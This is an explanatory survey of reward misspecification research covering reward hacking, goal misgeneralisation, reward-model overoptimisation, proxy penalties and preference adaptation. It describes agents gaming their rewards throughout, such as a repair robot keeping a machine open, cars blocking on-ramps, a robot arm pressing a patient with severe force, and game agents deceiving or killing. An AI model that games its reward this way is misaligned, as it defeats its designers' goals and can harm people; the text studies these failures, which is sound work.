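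A robot trained on the written reward opens the first machine that breaks and never closes it. No policy is worse by the designer's standard, even though the written reward for a finished repair is 20 times the reward for an open machine.

The result depends on how rarely machines break. If the average wait is 15 steps, finishing every repair earns 21 / 17 = 1.24 per step under the written reward, which is more than 1, so the robot does the repairs. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when the agent can't reach the real goal often but can easily repeat some step on the way to it. They prove this for a reward function that mixes the true reward with each situation's value, meaning how good the agent's prospects are from there. For any share of value in the mixture, however small, the robot leaves the machine open if repairs are valuable enough and breakdowns rare enough.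 For a share of 10%, the proof holds when a repair is worth more than 900 and the chance of a breakdown is below about 3%. A safe hint avoids the problem because it rewards opening the machine but not keeping it open.

Reward models can make the same mistake even when the designer is careful. Suppose people compare single steps and prefer the one that leads to better prospects, while the learning method assumes they are judging reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the reward model then learns the value of each situation as if it were the reward. In the repair example, it would give an open machine 18.6 more reward than waiting, and a finished repair 19.8 more. The robot could collect the 18.6 on every step by leaving the machine open.

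Something like this happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents learned Atari games from reward models trained on human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues admit that their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too strict for real cases like this one, so their proof applies here only by analogy.

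### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation. Its agents played CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded them only for reaching a coin. In training, the obstacles varied, so the agents learned to cope with new layouts, but the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places after training, the agents still jumped the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

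No one could have detected this from return in the training levels. If one agent seeks a coin worth 10 points and another seeks the end of the level, both follow the same route and earn 10 points when the coin is always at the end. More runs or a better average won't distinguish them. If the coin is somewhere else and the second agent misses it half the time, its average drops to 5. The agents differ only in what they would do in situations that training left out, like the two robots that never enter the cellar.

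Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in as few as 2% of training levels reduced the problem considerably. In the imagined comparison, that change would lower the second agent's average training reward from 10 to 9.9. A researcher would probably dismiss the gap as noise, but it can still affect what the agent learns, because on those levels only an agent that seeks the coin gets the reward reliably.

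The mistake in another of their experiments seems similar to the repair robot's, but here the fault was in the agents. They had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and they got reward only for the chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had learned to pursue keys as a goal, although keys were useful only for opening chests.

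The CoinRun agents may not have made a mistake, since nothing in their training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "reach the end". A person who had seen only those levels might also have guessed wrong. This ambiguity is still a problem for anyone who uses the agent. Adapting a pretrained agent often means putting it in situations that its training left out, and we can tell little from its earlier return about which goal it will pursue there.

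A wrong reward can also go unnoticed until the agent's environment changes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe in *Inverse Reward Design* a designer who writes a reward function with certain training situations in mind and makes sure it works in those. The agent then meets something new, such as a different type of terrain, where maximising the same reward leads to behaviour she doesn't want. They propose that the agent treat the written function as evidence of what she wants in those training situations, and avoid risks in unfamiliar ones.

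We can often tell these failures apart by scoring the new behaviour with the original reward function. On unfamiliar terrain, an agent with a wrong reward can earn a high return while doing something the designer objects to, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns a low return. A low return could also mean that the agent can't cope with the new levels, so somebody still has to watch whether it fails at the first obstacle or clears the obstacles and runs past the coin.

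### Which failures can a designer correct?

For some tasks, the reward and the goal are nearly the same. The rules of chess define a win, so a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing directly measures what the player is trying to do. Even then, not everyone would choose the strongest agent, because a beginner may want an opponent she can sometimes beat.

Reward hacking may also be less common than the famous cases suggest. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined reward functions that two automated methods had designed for 20 tasks with robot hands. Agents earned high reward while failing the task under 10.4% of one method's functions and 4.7% of the other's. A larger share of functions taught the agent nothing useful (21.2% and 12.6%), and in those cases the low return correctly indicated failure. The paper promotes a rival method, so understating these faults would not have helped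 its case.

Designers can correct many failures once they see them, and some, such as the boat circling in the lagoon, are obvious to anyone watching. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, perhaps because the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that correcting the reward for a few kinds of step may be enough. Their method collects human comparisons between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, then mainly lowers the reward for steps that the written function had overvalued. In their tests, this took far fewer human judgements than learning a reward function from scratch.

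Marklund and colleagues are less optimistic about fixing failures one at a time. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient brings no more reward, so the therapist keeps asking patients to resist for a minute and never moves on to longer periods. Its makers would notice and fix this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step towards recovery.

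A designer also has to be able to see the failure. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the results. Of 67 policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward on tasks such as making a humanoid robot walk or crawl. Two of the study's authors, who were the only raters, judged all 9 to be unnatural. Simple scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much reward. An odd gait might not matter to someone who just wants the robot to cross a room, but a robot that rocks in place doesn't cross it.

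Those faults are obvious on video. In another task from the same study, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force doesn't show on video, so a designer who relied on watching the robot could easily have approved the policy.

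## Does a good proxy stay good when an agent optimises it?

When nobody can measure a goal directly, a designer has to reward a substitute, which researchers call a proxy. People usually pick a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour they have already seen. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because congestion makes both worse. But self-driving cars rewarded for average speed might block the on-ramps, which could raise average speed while making commutes longer. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so records of ordinary driving would not show the problem.

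Training an agent to earn more proxy reward tends to lead it into cases where nobody has checked the proxy. To study this, researchers choose a second reward function to represent the goal and call it the true reward. They train the agent on the proxy and score it with the true reward.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe however the training goes. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy A has a higher expected return than some policy B under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when the true reward does not.

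Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable here. If one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it leads by at least 1. Counting the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most 1, so the owner never values the higher-scoring set less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

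Ignoring small differences in value can also be harmless or harmful, depending on the true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their combined value is only 2.5.

Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. One of these proxies leaves out the kitchen. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads earns an average of 0.5 under both reward functions. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the coin-tossing robot above the kitchen-cleaning one, which reverses the true ranking.

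Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment they consider. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

### Why randomness leaves only trivial cases

The reason is that return is linear in how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. If F(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted, then

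Expected return = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

In the game of pits and stars, for example, the bold policy falls into a pit 0.2 times per run on average, so pits reduce its return by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If an agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, its visit counts are the weighted average of theirs, so its return is the weighted average of their returns under any reward function.

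Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and that neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both functions, and some policy is worst under both. On each function's scale, let the worst policy be at 0% and the best at 100%. Now suppose a third policy is at 70% on the proxy's scale and 40% on the true reward's. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 55%, and the worst otherwise, is at 55% on both scales. The third policy is therefore better than this mixture under the proxy but worse under the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The same argument applies whenever a policy's two percentages differ, so every policy must be at the same percentage on both scales, and the two functions must rank all policies in the same order.

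An agent has to remember the coin toss to follow such a mixture. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory, which make a fresh random choice at every step. They also show that the result still holds when we consider only policies that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues argued, however, that a finite list of policies always has some useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies of unequal value, for example, any proxy that separates them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. A proxy may therefore rank ten finished agents well and still be unsafe for training an eleventh, because training isn't limited to those ten policies.

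Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts tiny disagreements and policies that no training process would ever find. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on human values, but it isn't a practical concern that training would miss this behaviour. The theorem shows that almost every proxy could mislead, but not how often or how badly proxies do.

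### What happens as agents become more capable

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. The main experiments varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Optimising five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. For four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in the agent's behaviour once the network passed a certain size.

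In the on-ramp case, one of the four, smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars and never merged, which raised both the average speed and the average commute time. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen a proxy that worked and had little warning of what a larger one would do.

Other kinds of ability had similar effects. In Riverraid, the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

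Most of these proxies would pass a simple correlation check. Across 30 runs of a policy, proxy and true reward were usually positively correlated, even when the policy was hacking the proxy. The correlation compares a policy's runs only with one another, so it can be high even when all of those runs are worse than another policy's.

More ability sometimes helped. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and earned more of both rewards. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

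### How far can a reward model be pushed?

For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model trained on people's choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimisation against such a proxy goes too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

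One method they used is best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers has the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation. They measured how far this moves the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the divergence, this curve fitted the gain in gold score:

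Gain = d(a − bd)

Here a is the rate at which the gold score rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The gain is greatest at d = a/2b = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 5. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse than answers picked at random, although their proxy scores are higher. With these values, losing the whole gain would take an impractical number of samples, while 100 answers provide most of the maximum gain. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point, and the gain then follows a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b.

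Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, so its fit at the higher values confirmed a prediction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used GPT-4, another language model, to judge the answers.

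Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be 2 points above the mean on the gold score, because half of their lead is noise. Selecting harder still raises the gold score, but by less than it raises the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as the answers become more extreme. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

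Larger proxy models held up better under optimisation, and so did proxies trained on more data, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, where larger networks did more damage, possibly because Gao and colleagues compared models at equal distances, while the traffic networks could move any distance from where they started. Gao and colleagues also tested only two sizes of language model.

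*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

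Their theory explains this very slow growth by treating the quality of each answer as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the best possible result, even with perfect use of the data, is the best of 2M draws. The expected best of N draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). By the √(log M) rule, 500 times as much data raises the limit by about 40%.

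The theory also suggests that the KL divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the allowed divergence therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The rule fitted the measurements closely, but log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not test the rule on human preferences. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that their own curves omit any gap between the gold model and what people actually want.

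### Staying near a reference policy

If a proxy is reliable only near familiar behaviour, a designer can penalise the agent for moving too far from it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this idea into its definition of reward hacking, which starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

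This is easier to satisfy than unhackability. The proxy can be wildly wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, and an agent that ends up mediocre hasn't hacked anything as long as it beats the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what the agent gains:

True gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The gains in proxy and true reward are both measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the agent's policy and the reference policy differ in how often they reach each situation and take each action there. Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent has raised its proxy reward by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2) / 0.8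 = −0.25, so the agent may have become worse. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

The usual penalty in RLHF is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, which increases less than the χ² divergence when behaviour is very unusual. Suppose the trained cars spend half their time standing on the on-ramp. If the reference drivers do so 1% of the time, the KL divergence between these two patterns of visits is 1.6 and the χ² divergence is 24. If they do so 0.01% of the time, KL rises only to 3.9, while χ² rises to about 2,500.

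Comparing only actions can also miss small differences that add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step looks similar action by action, but over many steps the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits detects this because the reference policy rarely puts the patient in such situations.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments. In the simplest, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

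| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

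Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the reference policy on every task. With the χ² penalty, it did better than the reference policy on every task. It achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward on the insulin task, but only 11% on the pandemic task, so preventing reward hacking can still leave an agent far from the goal. For the chatbot, each answer counts as a single action, so penalties on actions and on visits are the same, and χ² had only a small advantage over KL.

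These results use the best strength for each kind of penalty, chosen by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² and visit-based penalties also worked over a wider range of strengths. The insulin task shows that someone has to decide which reward is the true one. Here it is the patient's health, and the proxy puts too much weight on cost. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* instead used cost as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money, and health risk as the proxy.

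When a designer adapts a pretrained agent, that agent is the natural reference policy. Penalising departures from its behaviour makes most sense if it already behaves acceptably, because the penalty also discourages changes that would correct its faults.

### When a penalty is not enough

Gao and colleagues found little benefit from a KL penalty. It kept the language model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have worked as well. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

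Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A proxy's errors are light-tailed if very large ones are extremely rare, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if a few are enormous, as with people's wealth. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can earn as much proxy reward as you like without being any more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty.

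Suppose a language model gives a certain useless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000 when ordinary answers average 0. A new policy gives that answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by 10, but its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, less than the 0.19 from picking the better of two answers. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-million error would add about 4.8 to an answer's score, and the same change in policy would raise the average by only 0.05.

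The χ² divergence of this policy is about 100, so a χ² penalty discourages it much more. But the guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues requires knowing the correlation between proxy and true reward, including the effect of rare errors. A designer who checks 10,000 ordinary answers has only a 1% chance of seeing this error.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. Their objection is therefore more a warning about future sources of reward than an explanation of current failures. They think it deserves attention because heavy-tailed quantities are common elsewhere.

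### Repairing the proxy

A designer can also correct the proxy as the agent moves into new behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new reward model at intervals should raise the final gold score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This assumes that each new model is as reliable as the last, which they did not test.

Preference-Based Reward Repair, a method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learns a correction to add to the designer's proxy. In each round, it trains an agent on the corrected reward, asks a judge for new comparisons with the reference policy, and updates the correction.

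The correction stays close to zero where the proxy agrees with the judge, and mainly lowers the reward of the worse trajectory where they disagree. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a trajectory that blocks the on-ramp and 6 to one that merges, and the judge prefers the merge. Raising the merge's reward above 10 would also match the judge's preference, but it could reward any mistakes the reference policy made along the way. This happened when the researchers used an ordinary preference loss instead, and training became less stable.

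They tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and a harder version of the tomato task, with three runs each. After two rounds, it beat every rival on three tasks. On traffic, it matched the best rival, which learned a reward function from scratch. It eventually beat its reference policy on all four tasks. The reference policies were often poor (the traffic and insulin ones had imitated only a handful of demonstrations), and penalties for moving away from them gave worse results. Repair still matched or beat the rivals when the reference policy was an untrained network.

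A scripted teacher, rather than a person, compared complete trajectories using the true reward. In the insulin task, each trajectory covers 5,760 decisions, or 20 days of treatment at one decision every five minutes. A doctor might find two such records hard to compare, and her answers would probably be less consistent than the scripted teacher's.

A repaired reward function is still a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents on their repaired functions for longer than during the repair. The agents did as well as before or better on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse on the insulin task. A designer who reuses a repaired reward to adapt another agent may therefore need to collect new comparisons as that agent's behaviour changes.

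## What does return show about an agent adapted to someone's preferences?

When a designer adapts an agent to someone's preferences, the agent's goal can change while the reward used to score it stays the same. In the game of pits and stars, making the bold agent cautious to suit the beginner lowered its return from 6 to 4 under the original weights. If her dread of the pits is equivalent to a penalty of 30 per fall, the same change raises its return under her weights from 2 to 4. A researcher who reports only the first result will probably conclude that adaptation made the agent worse.

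### Runners adapted to new weights

Liu and colleagues designed a method called ALIGN-GAP for this kind of adaptation and tested it on three of D4RL's simulated runners: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. They first trained an agent on each task's own reward for 5 million steps. This reward has three parts, for staying healthy, moving forward and limiting effort. Instead of recruiting people to supply the new preferences, the researchers trained further agents on versions of the reward with different weights. Each of these agents supplied ten episodes of behaviour.

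ALIGN-GAP has three parts:

1. A reward model learns to score short stretches of the stand-in's behaviour higher than stretches of the original agent's.
2. The method subtracts a baseline from each score, namely the score the same stretch would get with the original agent's actions in place of the new ones. If the two scores are 3 and 2.5, the agent earns 0.5. It earns almost nothing for habits it already shared with the stand-in.
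3. The training reward changes gradually. A quarter of the way through the million steps of adaptation, it is 75% benchmark reward and 25% reward-model score. By the end, the benchmark reward counts for nothing.

The table gives HalfCheetah returns under the original benchmark reward. They appear to be normalised scores, since HalfCheetah's raw returns run into the thousands. The original agent scored 103.1.

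| Preference | Weights (health, forward, effort) | Stand-in | Adapted with ALIGN-GAP | Switched straight to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 125.3 | 124.9 | 110.7 |
| C | 1, 10, 1 | 105.3 | 104.4 | −0.1 |
| D | 1, 1, 10 | 114.7 | 107.4 | −0.5 |

Preference A gives no reward for moving forward, so its stand-in has no incentive to run and earns a return of about 2. If an agent adapts perfectly to Preference A, its return must therefore fall from 103 to about 2. On an ordinary leaderboard, this successful adaptation would look like a nearly complete loss of performance.

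An agent that has actually collapsed gets almost the same return. For preference C, the agent that switched straight to the reward model scored −0.1, although C's stand-in runs as well as the original agent does. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to unlearning, in which a sudden change of reward destroys what the agent already knew. Both agents therefore have a return near 0, and we can tell which one succeeded only because we know what each was supposed to do.

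A rise in return isn't clear evidence of success either. Three of the four stand-ins earned more of the original reward than the agent trained on it. An agent's return can therefore rise during adaptation because it is copying a better runner, even if it hasn't picked up that runner's preferences.

### Similar returns and different behaviour

Liu and colleagues also measured adaptation by the gap in return between an adapted agent and its stand-in, treating a small gap as a sign of similar behaviour. By this measure, starting from a pretrained agent helped. They trained agents from scratch with the learned reward, for as many steps as ALIGN-GAP used in pretraining and adaptation together. ALIGN-GAP came closer to the stand-in's return on 10 of 12 tasks.

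But two agents can earn the same return in different ways. In this invented example, both runners score 100 under the benchmark's equal weights:

| | Forward motion | Effort penalty | Equal weights | Forward × 10 | Effort × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady runner | 110 | 10 | 100 | 1,090 | 10 |
| Hard runner | 150 | 50 | 100 | 1,450 | −350 |

The two runners score the same under the benchmark reward, but someone who cares mostly about speed would choose a different runner from someone who cares mostly about effort.

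The study seems to contain a real example. The original HalfCheetah agent scored 103.1, close to the 105.3 scored by the stand-in for preference C. But when Liu and colleagues ranked nine agents, including the original, by how close each came to the stand-in under C's own reward, the original came last.

That result is hard to reconcile with the returns. An agent that only imitated the ten episodes, without pretraining, scored about −0.5 under the benchmark reward, so it was probably hardly running. Forward motion counts ten times as much under C, so this agent should be much further from the stand-in than the original agent is. Yet it ranked sixth, three places above the original. Liu and colleagues report the ranks but not the underlying returns, so the original agent's last place is weak evidence of different behaviour.

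They also compared their rankings with human evaluations and found a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. In a single list of nine agents, swapping the first with the third and the fourth with the sixth would give about 0.87. They don't say how many people took part or what those people were asked. The people seem to have compared each agent's movements with the stand-in's. If so, the correlation supports the rankings as a measure of visible resemblance. It doesn't show that anyone liked the way the stand-in moved, because the "preference" began as a set of weights that the researchers chose.

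The study's Atari experiments use recorded play, which an algorithm sorted into groups by style. In Space Invaders, one group seemed to concentrate on the second and fourth columns of invaders and another on the left side of the screen. The recordings come from a Google dataset of a program learning to play, so the players are agents too. On Pac-Man, the original agent scored 2,252 and one group averaged 148. ALIGN-GAP lowered the agent's score to 282, which counts as success because it is closer to the group's average. Liu and colleagues caution that a similar score doesn't guarantee a similar style, and they use pictures of the games to compare styles.

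### Steering game agents away from harm

A designer who wants an agent to behave better, not just differently, faces the same measurement problem. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games. Labels on its scenes record the points an agent earns, the power it gains over its surroundings, and ethical violations such as lying, stealing and killing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate agent to earn points in each of ten games, then steered these agents during play without retraining them.

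Their method trains a classifier for each trait, such as deception, to estimate whether an action shows it. The classifier's estimates give every available action a second probability, which is higher for actions that seem free of the trait. The steered agent mixes the two sets of probabilities:

New probability = (1 − α) × trained agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

If the trained agent would lie 90% of the time and the classifier's probability for lying is 10%, an agent steered at α = 0.5 lies half the time. At α = 1, the trained agent has no influence on the steered agent's behavior.

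Mujtaba and colleagues compared these agents with one trained with an "artificial conscience". This method lowers the estimated value of any action that a classifier flags as harmful, so the agent learns to earn points in other ways. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and power and violations are scaled so that random play scores 100. The steered rows are averages over agents that each targeted one trait.

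| Agent | Points | Power | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered towards fewer harms, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 103 | 106 |
| Steered towards fewer harms, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Steered towards fewer harms, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |

Steering at 0.5 removed all of the trained agent's excess violations over random play, but it also removed about 80% of the agent's lead in points, so the agent mostly became more like a random one. The fair comparison is between the conscience agent and the agent steered at 0.2, because they had the same number of violations. The conscience agent kept 89% of the lead in points, compared with 41% for the steered agent.

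Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents towards more violations. If the classifiers were responsible for the drop in total violations, this should have raised the total. Instead, at α = 0.2 the total fell from 162 to 108, almost the same as the 106 from steering towards fewer. At α = 0.8 it was 110 when steering towards more violations and 96 when steering towards fewer. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from disturbing the trained agent's choices, whichever way the classifier steers them.

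They don't explain this, but they note that agents can get caught in loops between scenes, which changes how many points they collect. An agent that repeats a loop that includes a theft would add to both its points and its violations each time. The trained agents' violations also varied widely between games. Trespassing averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325, so one or two games may account for much of the average.

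The classifiers had a clearer effect on the trait they targeted. At α = 0.8, steering against deception lowered its score to 71, and steering towards it raised the score to 159. Random play scores 100, so an agent scoring 71 avoids deception to some extent. This is the best evidence that steering achieved something beyond random play, but it is hard to see in the total because each agent targeted only one of ten kinds of violation. The total can also hide one kind of violation replacing another. Agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to fighting in these games.

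The classifiers' false alarms may explain part of the loss in points. The killing classifier caught 94% of the actions that involved killing, but its published accuracy figures imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms less risky than missed violations, but an agent that avoids about eight harmless actions for every killing will still miss many chances to score.

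Points would have been a poor guide to these agents' behavior. The conscience agent scores just below the agent trained for points, which is reasonable, but an agent steered fully away from harm scores about the same as one that chooses at random. Retraining with a conscience also requires a new training run for each game whenever the designer's priorities change, which the table doesn't show.

### Forgetting the original task

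Giving up running was right for preference A, but a person often wants the agent to keep doing its original task in a different style. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) used small numbers of new preferences to update robots' pretrained reward models. In one simulated task, a robot arm that could already close a drawer had to learn to close it from the right. After an ordinary update on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high reward only to a narrow set of movements on the right-hand side. The arm learned to avoid the left, but might push against the table instead of the drawer.

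The new comparisons concern only a small part of what the robot can do, and updating the reward model on them damages the reward everywhere else. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting. Their method, FLoRA, keeps the reward model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, an ordinary update can change all 65,536 weights. FLoRA builds its correction from two tables of numbers, one 256 × 16 and one 16 × 256, with only 8,192 entries in total. One table starts at zero, so the reward is initially unchanged.

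Every adapted agent was scored twice, once with the original reward and once with a reward for the new style. The table gives results for a simulated walker that had to learn to jump higher. Co-training is a competing method that also has access to the original reward model's training data.

| New comparisons | Method | Original reward | Style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Ordinary update | 328 | 722 |
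| 50 | FLoRA | 482 | 633 |
| 50 | Co-training | 561 | 826 |
| 100 | Ordinary update | 333 | 864 |
| 100 | FLoRA | 686 | 917 |
| 100 | Co-training | 622 | 916 |

With 50 comparisons, a researcher who used only the style reward would choose the ordinary update over FLoRA and miss how badly the agent now walked. Co-training outscored both methods on both rewards, but it needs the original data, which Marta and colleagues point out may not be available. With 100 comparisons, FLoRA did best on the original reward and matched co-training on style. These figures are averages of five runs, which varied a good deal, especially with 50 comparisons.

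Marta and colleagues also add the two returns, and report that FLoRA's total was on average 19% higher than the other methods' on the drawer task. But the sum depends on the scale of each reward, so it weights style against closing the drawer without anyone having decided how much each should count. With 200 comparisons, FLoRA scored 3,576 on the original drawer task and −94 on style, for a total of 3,482. The ordinary update scored 2,971 and −18, for a total of 2,953. If the style reward were ten times larger, it would express the same preference about style, but the totals would be 2,636 for FLoRA and 2,791 for the ordinary update, which would then have the higher total.

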